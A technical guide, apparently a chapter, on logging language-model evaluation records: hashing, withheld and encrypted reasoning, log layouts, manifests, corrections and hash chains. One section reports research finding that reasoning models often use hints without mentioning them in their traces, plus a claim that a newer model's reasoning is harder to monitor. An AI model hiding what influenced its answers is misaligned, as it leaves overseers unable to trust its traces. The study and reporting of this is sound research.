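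If a later fetch returns the same content, the archive can write a *revisit* record, which contains the new date and the payload digest but no second copy. Another kind of revisit record relies on the server's report that nothing has changed. Common Crawl's *WARC Content-Type header in revisit records* gives a February 2026 example in which a server reported that a German Wikipedia page had not changed since a capture in January. The digest in that record is a block digest, so it identifies the server's short reply rather than the page. An analyst who compared it with the January page's digest would wrongly conclude that the page had changed. For the policy project, downloading and hashing each page again is more reliable than relying on 40 companies' servers to report changes.

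A *conversion* record stores a transformed version of earlier content. Common Crawl, which publishes large collections of web pages, uses these records for the plain text it extracts from the pages and gives each text its own digest. Its list of known errors includes a bug in detecting the character encoding of some pages. Such a bug can garble the text and change its digest while the stored page remains intact, as in the PDF example.

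Archive software usually finds a record by web address and time. An IIPC proposal on duplicates notes that archives typically have no index of digests, which makes it hard to find the same content under another address. A group that adopts the format should therefore build such an index. According to Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification*, the newer package format WACZ includes a manifest with the hash of every file.

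### Texts that someone can guess

Researchers who work with private documents may want to publish only the digests, but this does not make the documents anonymous. Nobody can calculate a text from its digest, but anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. If the text can only be "yes" or "no", two guesses are enough. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that an attacker can recover a Social Security number from its hash this way in seconds.

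A long text can be just as easy to guess if most of it is known. Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff uses a standard warning letter in which only the name and date vary. An outsider with the template and a staff list has 3.65 million candidates for a given year, and an ordinary computer can hash them all quickly. Someone who already has a copy of a particular letter can confirm without guessing that the researchers read it.

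An observer can use a digest to connect records even without recovering the text. The FTC brought a case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through the hashed network addresses of their devices. The hash concealed the address but stayed the same on every visit, so it still identified the device.

A *keyed hash*, such as HMAC, computes the value from the text and a secret key. An outsider without the key cannot test guesses, while the group can still check whether two texts are the same. The file names in the store need this protection too if outsiders can see them. However, outsiders then need the key to verify a text, and with it they could also test guesses. Plain digests therefore suit the public policies, and keyed ones suit private letters.

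A keyed hash still gives the same value for the same text, so an observer can connect the records of a letter that appears several times. The group must store the key apart from the records and back it up, because it can't check old values without the key. If it changes the key during the year, every text gets a different value and appears to be new. Each record should therefore include the key's version number, but never the key itself.

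## Recording reasoning that the provider withholds

The sample record counts 41 output tokens for the answer "No.", which needs only two or three. The model used the rest for reasoning, but the record replaces that text with the note "withheld_by_provider". With another model or other settings, the field might contain the complete reasoning trace, a summary by a different model, or encrypted text. Only the complete trace shows what the model generated before its answer, so the record must label which of these it contains.

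### Full text, summaries and encrypted blocks

A reasoning trace is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post from August 2026, shows how gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, produces one. The model generates a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its reasoning, and then generates another marker that opens the channel for the final answer. A parser separates the two texts at these markers. Anyone who runs such a model can save everything it generates, and should do so before parsing, because a parser that misses a marker could lose the reasoning or put it in the answer.

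OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes these full traces as material for analysis and safety research. It advises developers not to show them to end users, because a trace may contain harmful content or reveal instructions the developer meant to keep private.

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the full text of their hosted models' reasoning. Users can instead get a readable *summary* and an *encrypted block*, which contains the reasoning in a form that only the provider can read. The client, the program that sends the requests, returns the block with its next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. This matters most for agents. When a model calls a tool, it stops generating until the result arrives, and without the block it would have to continue without the reasoning that led to the call. Google's models use blocks in the same way, and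 Google's *Thought Signatures* tells developers to return each one exactly as received.

| Form | Human reading | Text search | Continuing the conversation | Checking years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes, though it may be long and confusing | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the model | Yes, if the file survives |
| Summary | Yes, as another model's account | Only for what the summary mentions | No | The summary remains readable, but nobody can compare it with the full text |
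| Encrypted block | No | No | Yes, within the provider's limits | Only if the provider can still decrypt it and agrees to |

The policy project has little use for encrypted blocks because each draw is a single request, with no later turns. The group could send a block back with a follow-up question, such as "Which sentence decided your answer?" The model would then generate a new reply that draws on the old reasoning, but the reply might still leave out what mattered.

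### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar arrangements but different defaults. The table combines OpenAI's rules with those in Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google Cloud's *사고 서명*, the Korean version of the page on thought signatures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable summary | On request; the newest models may require the organization to verify its identity | On request for newer models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Depends on a setting, "include_thoughts" |
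| Encrypted block | By default when OpenAI does not store the response | With each block of reasoning | Always generated by Gemini 3 and later models |
| Models that can use the block | The same family, if at least as capable | A list that differs for each model | Compatible families and tiers |
| Accounts that can use it | The same organization, with further limits on users | For some new models, only the original account or a linked one | The same Google Cloud project |
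| Time limit | Treat as unknown | Treat as unknown | None |

If the group's script asks a recent Claude model about a policy and leaves the display setting at its default, the response includes a reasoning block with an empty text field. Anthropic still charges for all the reasoning tokens, so the group can tell from the bill that the model reasoned, but not what it wrote. The group can't request a summary of that reasoning afterwards. It would have to run the model again, which would produce different reasoning.

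When the script does request a summary, it is written by a different model from the one that answered. If the summary of a reading has "the company will invite outside experts" where the policy has "may invite", either model could have made the mistake. With older Claude models, up to Opus and Sonnet 4.6, summaries are also more detailed at the start, so they are more likely to include a phrase from early in the reasoning than one from near the end.

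The group can't reliably obtain the withheld reasoning by asking the model to include it in its answer. Several Claude models may refuse such a request, and a parser that doesn't check for refusals could record the refusal as a "no".

### Why a summary may be missing

A model can reason and still return an empty reasoning summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked o3 for detailed summaries and received none in over 90% of cases. One model response posted in the thread has an empty summary but a count of 512 reasoning tokens. OpenAI staff linked the problem to long conversations and tool calls and said they had reversed the change that caused it, but some users replied that it persisted. Staff later replied that o3 was known to omit summaries under certain conditions, particularly when the request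 included tools.

If omissions depend on the task, the summaries the provider returns are a biased sample. An analyst who reads only the summaries in an agent's log may learn much more about how the agent wrote its final answers than about how it chose its tools.

One developer in the thread filled the gaps by having another model invent reasoning to show users while they waited. Such text might be harmless on a screen, but if it were logged under "reasoning", a later reader could mistake it for evidence about the original model. The record should therefore identify the source of every summary.

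Anthropic's responses may also lack readable reasoning because the model skipped reasoning on a simple request, in which case the response has no reasoning block. Anthropic may also withhold a passage for safety and return it as a "redacted" block with no readable text. Code that saves only ordinary reasoning blocks will lose the redacted ones without warning.

Between tool calls, some Claude models also write *progress updates*, which are short notes for the person watching an agent. When summaries are switched on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning summaries, and Anthropic provides no way to tell them apart. If the output limit cuts a response short, the last block may contain a stock sentence about the interruption instead of a summary or update. Anyone searching an agent's log for reasoning may therefore count these updates and stock sentences by mistake.

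### How long an encrypted block remains usable

Google sets no expiry date for its blocks, but using them requires a model that can read them. Google's smaller Flash-Lite models cannot use reasoning from its larger models, and an older model family cannot use reasoning from a newer one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, but no other model can read them. If Anthropic retired both without a compatible successor, even a perfect copy of the blocks would be unusable.

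A block also depends on the conversation around it. Suppose an agent fetches a policy with a tool, the tool returns garbled text, and the group later corrects that text in the log and resumes the session from there. The result will depend on the provider:

- On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows the edit and can report the reason in the response, in a field called "input_transformations".
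- Google leaves out the reasoning that no longer matches but still processes the request.
- Anthropic's newest models check the text before each block, and the request may fail with an error.

When the request succeeds, the agent continues without its earlier reasoning. If it then reaches a different conclusion, the corrected policy text may not be the cause. The group should save any notice that reasoning was removed along with the new answer.

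Storage can also damage a block. Google rejects shortened or altered blocks and recommends storing them in a database field with no length limit. Blocks can be large. In *thoughtSignature is TOO LARGE to persist*, a user of Google's developer forum reported a 1.4-megabyte block from an image model. At that size, 10,400 calls would need about 15 gigabytes, although text readings should need far less.

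Encrypted blocks contain reasoning that the provider withholds, so a group should treat them as sensitive and remove them from any log it shares.

### Labelling the form in the record

A field's meaning can change when the model changes. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Suppose the group had switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Claude 4 model mid-series and saved both kinds of text as "reasoning_trace". The average trace might have fallen from 600 words to 80 in one week, and an analyst could have concluded that the new model gave each policy less thought. A search for the word "may" would also have found fewer matches, even if the new model considered the word just as often.

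Separate fields prevent this mistake better than a note in the documentation. *Class ResponseReasoningItem*, part of OpenAI's software library for Java, has one field for the summary, one for the reasoning text and one for the encrypted content. The policy project could do the same and replace the single "reasoning_trace" field in its sample record with the following, again with invented values:

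```json
"reasoning": {
  "full_text": null,
  "summary": "The policy says the company may invite outside experts. That is optional, so the answer is no.",
  "summary_author": "provider",
  "summary_status": "returned",
  "encrypted_block": "received_not_kept",
  "reasoning_tokens": 38
}
```

A program that analyzes full traces reads only "full_text". If the provider has withheld the trace, the program finds nothing there and skips the record, so it cannot mistake the summary for a trace. Anyone studying the summaries has to select them deliberately, and should compare them only with summaries from the same provider and model.

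The "summary_status" field records why a summary is empty. Its other values could be "not_requested", "requested_but_empty", "redacted", "no_reasoning" and "unknown". The token count helps distinguish them, since 512 reasoning tokens with an empty summary would rule out "no_reasoning". For old records with a single unlabelled field, the group can often work out the form from the model's name and the date. Where it can't, it should mark the form as unknown and exclude the text from any analysis of full traces.

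The record should also include the *reasoning effort*, a setting that influences how much the model reasons, because changing it can lengthen or shorten the traces. In long sessions, the value should come from the request log, because OpenAI's responses continue to report the original level if a developer changes the effort partway through a conversation.

### What a full trace is evidence of

A full trace shows the text the model generated before its answer. That text was part of the input the model used to compute the answer, so it could have influenced the result. But the trace may leave out other influences.

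Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a statement that a professor favoured the answer, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint, and corrected the score for switches expected by chance. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

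Traces that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models did not leave the hints out for lack of space. The team also trained a model further by rewarding correct answers on difficult tasks. The model's traces mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

These results mean that when a trace doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a company's reputation sways the model in 20 of 100 readings, and the model mentions reputation in 5 of those 20 traces and in none of the others. Of the 95 traces that don't mention reputation, 15 come from readings that it swayed. The lack of a mention therefore lowers the probability that reputation swayed a reading only from 20% to about 16%. The group would learn more by replacing the company's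 name with a neutral one and having the model read the policy again, the same method Chen's team used with hints.

The experiment is a limited guide to how models read documents. A hint that names the answer requires no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. A model that has to compare several clauses may write down more of its reasoning. The percentages also describe two models from early 2025 and may not apply to later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

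Outside researchers would also struggle to repeat the experiment on a model that returns only summaries. If a summary did not mention the hint, they could not tell whether the model had left it out of its reasoning or the summarizer had dropped it. With an open-weight model, they can check the full reasoning.

### Errors that a trace can expose

An incomplete explanation can still contain a visible mistake. If the model misreads "may invite outside experts" as a commitment every time it is sampled, the outputs contain only the word "yes". But a trace might include the sentence "The company will invite outside experts every year", which anyone can check against the stored policy and recognize as a misreading.

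Another trace might begin, "An outside audit means an examination of the company's accounts." The model has then misinterpreted the question rather than the policy, and the group should define "outside audit" in its prompt. A trace might also contain a remark that the document breaks off mid-sentence, which would lead the group to check the script's length limit. Each of these problems needs a different correction, and a one-word answer doesn't show which one is needed.

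These checks work even if the trace is an incomplete account of why the model answered as it did, because the reader only compares a statement in the trace with the policy or the prompt, both of which the group has stored. The misreading may not have caused the wrong answer, so after correcting the prompt the group should run several new draws to see whether the answers change. The label may also be wrong even if the trace has no visible mistake.

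Summaries can provide the same kind of lead, though the source of the error is less certain. If the summaries of all five draws replace "may" with "will", the group has good reason to examine how the model handles that sentence, for example by asking it to quote the passage that supports its answer. The quotation is then part of the output, so a program can check whether the exact words appear in the policy.

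## Choosing between one log and several

The policy project will have 10,400 records after a year, and the group has to decide how to divide them among files. The decision makes little difference in the first week, but it starts to matter when two scripts run at the same time, a disk error damages a file, or an analyst wants every reading of one company's policy since January.

### Four layouts

The simplest layout is one *append-only* file, where the script adds each record to the end and never changes earlier ones. JSON Lines, a format with one JSON record per line, suits this because a program can read the file line by line, and a crash during writing usually spoils only the last line. If the group used one large JSON list instead, a missing bracket at the end would stop most programs from reading any of the records.

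With *one file per run*, each execution of the script writes its own log. Inspect does this for every task it evaluates. According to UK AISI, the file names begin with the time by default, so an ordinary directory listing shows the logs in chronological order. The policy project would produce 52 files a year, each with 200 records.

*Partitions* divide the records by a stated rule, such as the month, the model or the project. The *Every Eval Ever* database has a folder for each benchmark, with subfolders for developers and their models. The rule should use a value that never changes and that everyone writes the same way. The request date works if the group fixes a time zone, but model names are often unsuitable. Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 most frequent models in the database has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. An analyst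 who searched for one spelling would miss about half of the runs.

An *index with a text store* keeps each long text once, under its digest. A small record holds the label, settings and times, and refers to the text by that digest. The group should store pieces of the finished prompt, rather than the template and the values inserted into it, and should also record the digest of the whole prompt so that a program joining the pieces can check that it has rebuilt the exact input.

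| | One append-only file | One file per run | Partitions | Index with a text store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Order of writing | Start time of each run | Sort by time after combining | Times are in the index |
| Simultaneous writers | Need a lock | Each has its own file | Conflict if they share a partition | Need a lock for the index |
| Damaged file | Can affect the whole series | Affects one run | Affects one partition | A lost text affects every record that refers to it |
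| Searching everything | One pass | Open every file | Fast only if the question fits the rule | Fast for fields in the index, slower for text |
| Separate access rights | No | By run | By partition | Only with separate text stores |
| Deleting a record | Rewrite the whole file | Rewrite one run | Rewrite one partition | Check first whether other records use the text |
| Change of schema | Old and new records share a file | Versions differ between runs | Versions differ between partitions | The index changes but the texts do not |

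Projects can combine these layouts. Inspect, for example, writes one file per run and stores repeated texts only once within each file.

### Order and simultaneous writers

If two copies of the script append to the same file and each writes a long record in several steps, part of one record can end up in the middle of the other, which makes both unreadable. A *lock* prevents this by making one copy wait until the other has finished writing.

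On cloud storage, two programs can also download the same log, add different records and upload their versions, and the second upload then erases the first program's addition. Inspect offers a *conditional write* for Amazon S3, in which the program sends a code identifying the version it read and S3 rejects the upload if the file has changed since. UK AISI warns that programs can overwrite files in Hugging Face's storage buckets, and advises using a unique folder for each shared run.

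Separate files avoid most of these conflicts, but the programs may still conflict over something else they share. AISI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to Inspect, records two such cases from June 2026. Inspect holds samples in a temporary database during a run, and reading and writing at the same time could fail because the database was locked. In rare cases, evaluations that shared a log directory could not open a database file.

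When the script sends 40 requests at once, the log lists them in the order their answers arrive, which can differ from the order they were sent. Sorting by the time sent corrects this for the policy project, but for agents with parallel calls, the times don't show which call led to which. The traces that Gretz and colleagues released don't record these links, so their replay software infers them. If a request contains a message that matches an earlier call's output, the software treats it as a continuation of that call. Otherwise it picks the closest earlier call that had already ended. A logging program can avoid this guesswork by recording the preceding call's identifier when it is available.

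### Opening and searching many files

Inspect's log files are either plain-text .json files or compressed .eval files, which typically take up one eighth of the space. A program can read a single sample from an .eval file without loading the others, whereas a .json file above 50 megabytes can be slow to open in Inspect's viewer. Someone studying only the failed samples can read the short summaries first and then open the samples that contain errors.

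Each log also has a *header* with the settings and overall scores, which helps people find the right file. Reading a header can be slow if the software has to go through the samples first. AISI fixed this for .json logs in June 2026, cutting the time for one 29-megabyte file on S3 from about 47 seconds to 0.4. An earlier change, in February, let Inspect read many headers in parallel and cut the time for about 600 files from over 12 minutes to about 12 seconds.

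Headers help only with questions about whole runs. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a function that lists all the logs in a directory and can filter them, but the filter receives only the header. To find every answer that contains the word "audit", a program has to open the samples or search an index built from them. *Inspect*, a documentation page from the AI research lab Transluce, describes a tool that converts a directory of .eval files and uploads them to Docent, the lab's system for analyzing agent runs. A team can therefore write separate files and still search them together.

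A crash may leave a log incomplete. AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that rebuilds such a log from the temporary database. By default, the command marks unfinished samples as cancelled, so a retry runs them again. The policy script could get similar protection by writing each record to disk as soon as the answer arrives, rather than saving all 200 at the end.

### How much text repeats

In a conversation, the client usually sends the earlier messages again with every request. If each turn adds *a* tokens, the first request has *a* tokens, the second has 2*a*, and the last of *k* turns has *ka*. A log that stores every request in full contains

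*a* + 2*a* + … + *ka* = *a* · *k*(*k* + 1) / 2 tokens.

For 100 turns of 1,000 tokens, this comes to 5.05 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. For 200 turns, it comes to 20.1 million. The agent sessions from Gretz and colleagues average 24 calls. A session of that length, with turns of equal length, would take 12.5 times the space its text requires.

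Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored a repeated message once and referred to it from each call that includes it. The same version introduced a newer compression method, zstd. According to UK AISI, the two changes together reduced logs to about a tenth of their previous size on typical agent benchmarks, and by more on longer tasks.

The references take up space too. If every request lists the digests of all its messages, a conversation of 100 turns needs 5,050 references. At 64 characters each, they take up 323 kilobytes, compared with 400 kilobytes for the text itself (at about four characters per token). A range of positions, such as "messages 1 to 57", takes much less space.

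Software that reads the log must be able to follow the references. Only version 0.4.22 or later of Inspect Scout, a program for analyzing Inspect's logs, can read the condensed format. The group should therefore keep a copy of the software that wrote its logs, or convert the logs to a plain format for long-term storage.

Shared text is also risky if a program can edit it. In October 2026, AISI fixed a bug that let logged inputs and outputs change when an agent later edited a message, so the log would show the edited message in a request that had contained the original. Storing each text under its digest guards against this.

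In the policy project, the repetition comes from the documents. Assume that each record contains 48 kilobytes of policy text and 8.8 kilobytes of other content:

| | Policy text | Other content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in each of 10,400 records | 499 MB | 92 MB | 591 MB |
| Each of 120 document versions stored once | 6 MB | 92 MB | 97 MB |

The second layout needs about a sixth of the space. Ordinary compression may not save as much. The widely used program gzip finds repeated text only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it would miss a second copy of a 48-kilobyte policy.

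Saving 494 megabytes hardly matters on a laptop, but it can matter more on cloud storage, where a program often has to upload a whole file again to add one record. If the script keeps one log and uploads it after each weekly run, it sends 11.4 megabytes the first week and 591 megabytes the last, or about 15.7 gigabytes over the year. With one file per run, it sends each record once, for a total of 591 megabytes. Inspect had a similar problem within single runs, because it uploaded the whole .eval file to S3 each time it saved new samples. In October 2026, AISI changed Inspect to upload only the samples added since the last save.

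### Keeping results apart from individual answers

Most people who look up an evaluation want the score and the settings, which fit into a few kilobytes, while the individual answers may take up gigabytes. *Every Eval Ever* therefore stores an aggregate record in one JSON file and the individual answers, or instances, in a JSON Lines file beside it. Both file names contain the same unique identifier. The aggregate record gives the instance file's path, checksum and number of rows, so a reader who has only the aggregate file can tell what is missing.

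Each row in the instance file repeats the identifiers of the run and the model. This takes up some space, but it lets an analyst filter the rows without opening the aggregate file. The file can have more rows than questions, because Batzner and colleagues ask contributors to write a separate row for each score that a question contributes to. A file with 2,000 rows might hold 1,000 questions that a grader marked for both accuracy and style.

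The policy project could divide its records the same way. A small weekly file would list each company, its five labels and the document's digest, and a larger file would contain the full records. The group could share the small file widely and restrict the large one, which might include reasoning summaries or error messages that reveal details of the group's systems. The group should generate the small file from the large one, because people who correct labels by hand in both will eventually forget to update one of them.

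Splitting a run across more files creates more ways to lose part of it. HELM, the evaluation framework whose records Batzner's team compared with its own, stores each run in several files. If the file with the aggregate statistics is missing, the *Every Eval Ever* converter can still produce a valid record, but the record's list of scores may be empty.

### How partitions fail

An analysis script usually opens every file it finds in a folder, so a missing file causes no error. Suppose the group stores its readings in one file per industry, and ten of the 40 policies commit to an outside audit, including all five in the bank file. If the bank file fails to copy, the script counts five commitments among 35 policies, and the share falls from 25% to 14%. The group might then wrongly report that companies are abandoning outside audits.

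Several faults that AISI fixed in 2026 could have caused this kind of silent loss:

- In February, the code that reads sample summaries skipped the last one.
- In August, a failed login to Microsoft's Azure storage produced a warning and an empty list of logs.
- In September, Inspect could treat the log of a cancelled task as complete and reuse it, so the samples still waiting never ran.
- In October, some truncated logs looked empty instead of causing an error.

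In each case the remaining data could look normal. The faults also show why an empty result needs two codes, one for "there are no records" and one for "the program could not read them".

When someone retries an interrupted evaluation in Inspect, the new log repeats the completed samples from the interrupted one. Both logs have the same task identifier, so an analyst can find the pair and keep the later one. Matching samples between the logs also requires stable sample identifiers. If the samples have only automatic numbers and someone shuffles the dataset, sample 12 may be a different question in the second log.

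*Every Eval Ever* gives each run its own identifier and accepts likely duplicates with a warning, because two runs with the same model and benchmark may both be genuine. The analyst has to decide which records to count. The policy group can make this easier by giving each planned draw a fixed identifier, such as "2026-w37-policy-17-draw-3". Two records with that identifier and the same response identifier are copies. If the response identifiers differ, the model answered twice, and the group needs a rule for which answer to use, such as the first complete one. It should choose the rule before it looks at the labels, so nobody can pick the more convenient answer.

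Two files can have matching identifiers but contain different questions. Batzner and colleagues reran a benchmark for judging whether two product listings describe the same item. The official file and their own each had 1,000 examples with identical identifiers, but no prompts in common. A different version of a data-processing library had reordered the rows before HELM chose and numbered the examples. Joining the files by identifier would have compared answers to different questions. The team instead joined them by a digest of each prompt and its reference answer, and found no matches.

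Partitions can also end up with different schemas. Suppose a programmer renames the field "label" to "answer" in July. A script that counts the records where "label" is "yes" will find none from July onward, and it may report that every company dropped its commitment. One of the converters for *Every Eval Ever* can similarly turn a missing value into a bad result. If it finds no numeric score for an example, it records a score of zero and marks the answer as wrong.

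Changes in data type are harder to notice. Until October 2026, editing the tags of a .json log in Inspect could turn numbers in its header into text. A program searching for a temperature of 0.7 may then miss the text "0.7".

To limit such problems, *Every Eval Ever* stores the schema version in each record and rejects unknown fields at the top level, which catches many misspelled field names. Old records remain valid under the version their contributors used. The policy group can do the same and write a small program that translates old records for analysis without changing the original files.

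### Checking the files against a manifest

A *manifest* lists each file in a store with its record count and digest. The table below is an invented manifest for three weeks of the policy project, without digests. The expected record count is 40 policies times five draws. Refusals and errors have their own records, so they don't lower the count.

| File | Schema version | Expected | Records | Different draws |
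|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-w36.jsonl | 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2026-w37.jsonl | 3 | 200 | 215 | 200 |
| 2026-w38.jsonl | 4 | 200 | 185 | 185 |
| Total | | 600 | 600 | 585 |

The total number of records is as expected, but two of the three files have errors. In week 37, a retry wrote 15 draws twice. In week 38, 15 draws are missing, perhaps all the readings of three policies. The schema changed that week, so the group should first check whether the new code skipped those policies.

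The expected numbers must come from the plan for the run, not from the files. If a program creates the manifest by counting the files in the folder, a missing file will be missing from the manifest too. The script should write the expected number before it sends the first request. When the run ends, the script should close the file, count the records, compute the digest and complete the entry, so that an entry without a digest means the run never finished.

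Inspect has a similar check for runs that several computers share. Each computer writes a partial log, called a *shard*, and a command merges the shards. The user can give the command the intended number of samples or their exact identifiers. The command merges an incomplete set only if the user explicitly allows it, and marks the merged log as unfinished or failed. It can delete the shards, but only after producing a complete log.

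Counting records cannot detect one that has the right identifier but the wrong contents. The file's digest reveals later damage, but it will match if the script originally wrote a bad record. The group still needs to read a few records from each run.

### What to choose

A lone researcher with one script should usually keep a single JSON Lines file with complete prompts. Only one program writes to the file, so it needs no lock. Each line can be understood without a second file, and a search takes one pass. For the policy project, the file would reach 591 megabytes in a year, which a laptop can handle. After each run, the researcher should record the line count and copy the file to another disk. Someone who works with agents or uploads logs to cloud storage should instead use one file per run, with software that stores repeated messages only once.

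A team should write one file per run and put each project in its own folder. People can then work at the same time without writing to the same file, and the team can give each person access to only the projects they need. If the projects use a text store, each should have its own, even if that means storing some documents twice. In a shared store, permission to read one project's texts could expose another's. The team also needs a manifest of all runs, including cancelled ones, because nobody will remember every run a colleague started. To search across projects, the team can load the files into a database and rebuild it if the schema changes.

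A public archive should combine a small index with a text store and divide the full records by deposit date. Readers can then find a result in the index and download only the files they need. Deposit date works better than model name because contributors spell names differently, and because the archive can permanently close each month's partition when the month ends. The archive should also publish the manifest, since outside readers have no other way to know whether their copy is complete. This layout takes the most work to build, but the staff only have to do it once, while every user of a badly organized archive has to sort out the files again.

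## Protecting, correcting and deleting records

People have ordinary reasons to change stored records. A parser mislabels an answer, a contributor uploads the wrong file, or someone asks a research group to delete a letter about them. If the group overwrites the old record, later readers cannot tell what it contained, but if the group forbids all changes, it cannot delete the letter.

### Correcting without overwriting

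Suppose the model answered, "Yes, but only every third year," and the group's parser, which accepted only a bare "yes", recorded "no". A researcher who notices the mistake should leave the original record alone and add a correction, as in this invented example:

```json
{
  "record_id": "correction-014",
  "corrects": "2026-w37-policy-22-draw-4",
  "field": "reading.label",
  "old_value": "no",
  "new_value": "yes",
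  "author": "researcher-2",
  "date": "2026-09-21",
  "reason": "The parser did not accept a yes followed by other words."
}
```

Because each correction is dated, a later reader can reproduce old results. If the group published a figure on 15 September, a program can recompute it by ignoring every correction made after that day.

This correction changes a label that did not follow from the output. If the model had misread the policy and answered "no", the label "no" would still match the output, and the researcher's own judgement would belong in a separate field. Replacing the label with that judgement would make the model look more accurate than it was.

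The evaluation framework Inspect has a function for editing scores that keeps the original value and every later one. According to UK AISI, each edit can include its author and reason, and Inspect recomputes the overall results by default. If an edit includes new metadata, it replaces the old metadata, which might include a grader's explanation, but the old version stays in the score's history. Inspect also keeps a history of changes to a log's tags. However, anyone with permission to write to the log file can change a score without using these functions, and the change will not appear in the history.

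*Every Eval Ever*, the database of published results, does not allow edits to the contents of accepted records. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If a result came from faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason, but keep it so that others can still reproduce analyses that used it. They can also mark a record as disputed, but they do not decide between valid runs that conflict. Batzner and colleagues call these correction rules a proposal, since no dispute had yet arisen.

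The proposal to add a link or a retraction mark to the old record would cause trouble in a store that checks digests. The addition changes the record's bytes, so its digest no longer matches. The policy group can avoid this by putting corrections and retractions in a separate file and leaving completed weekly files untouched. A program that loads the records can then apply the corrections.

### How a hash chain works

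A *hash chain* makes hidden changes easier to detect by linking each record to all the records before it. For record number *i*, the logging program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous chain value, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the program joins the two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value. For five draws about one policy, the calculation is:

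```
h1 = H(start || r1)
h2 = H(h1 || r2)
h3 = H(h2 || r3)
h4 = H(h3 || r4)
h5 = H(h4 || r5)
```

The program stores each chain value beside its record. To check the log, a verifier recalculates each value and compares the result with the stored one.

Suppose someone changes the answer in record 3 from "no" to "yes". The verifier computes a new value from h2 and the altered record, and this value doesn't match the stored h3. The person could replace h3 as well, but the original h3 was used to compute h4, so the check would then fail at record 4. To remove every mismatch, they have to recompute all the values from record 3 onward.

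| What the person replaces | Where the check first fails |
|---|---|
| Record 3 | Record 3 |
| Record 3 and h3 | Record 4 |
| Record 3, h3 and h4 | Record 5 |
| Record 3, h3, h4 and h5 | Nowhere |

The last row shows the main weakness of a chain that only its owner holds. The formula is public and needs no secret, so an ordinary laptop could rebuild the chain for all 10,400 of the group's records within seconds.

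The remedy is to deposit the latest chain value with someone else, such as a university library or a public timestamping service. If the library has the original h5, comparing it with the final value of the rebuilt chain will reveal the change. The library needs to store only 64 characters and the date, which reveal nothing useful about the policies.

Lodging the value also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes record 5 and its chain value, the remaining four records still pass every check. Only the lodged value, or a separate note that there were five records, reveals that one is missing.

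The protection starts when the other party receives the value. If the group sends a value every Friday, someone can still alter Monday's records on Thursday and rebuild the chain before that Friday's value is sent. The group should also use the same recipient each week. Otherwise it could prepare two versions of the log, send each version's value to a different person, and later show whichever version suited it.

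The verifier must hash exactly the same bytes as the logging program, so it is safest to hash each line as it is stored in the file.

### Joining the chains of several files

If each weekly run has its own file, each file can have its own chain. Two programs can then write at the same time without waiting for each other's latest value. But after a year the group would have 52 chains, and someone could remove a whole file without breaking the other chains.

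The manifest can link the record files. When a run ends, the script adds a row with the file's name, record count and last chain value. It then hashes the manifest, and the group deposits the digest with the library. If someone rebuilds the chain for week 36, its last value will no longer match the manifest. If they also change the manifest, its digest will no longer match the library's copy. If someone removes a file, its row in the manifest will have no matching file.

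An outsider can also check one file against the manifest and the lodged digest without access to the other files. A team can therefore let a reviewer examine one project while keeping the rest private, although the manifest reveals the names and sizes of the other files.

### An audit trail for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes using a hash chain to record the history of a whole AI system. The log covers the choice of model, its training data, evaluations, deployment and later incidents. It also includes human decisions, such as who approved a new version, for what purpose and under what conditions. Many organizations have this information scattered across emails, configuration files and other systems.

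The team built a small open-source Python library as a proof of concept. One component records events during model training, and another records requests to a running model. A command-line tool prompts staff for the owner and reason when they approve a change or waive a rule. All three write to a JSON Lines file with a SHA-256 hash chain. A verifier reports whether the chain is intact, how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

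The policy group could use the same approach to record why it raised the limit on a policy's length. The individual readings would show that the prompts became longer, and the decision log would show who made the change and what they hoped to fix.

The library has not been tested in a working organization. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate it with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts medical notes, and describe what investigators could look up. They leave to future research how developers, auditors and regulators would use such a log, and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

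The paper also claims that replaying the chain and checking any signatures can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. This claim is too strong for the basic design, since an owner can rebuild the chain or cut off its end. The paper mentions storing values with an outside service, but as an option rather than part of the library.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A chain can reveal changes made after the program wrote a record, but it cannot show that the record was true when written. If a faulty script attaches the wrong company's name to an answer, the chain will preserve that mistake.

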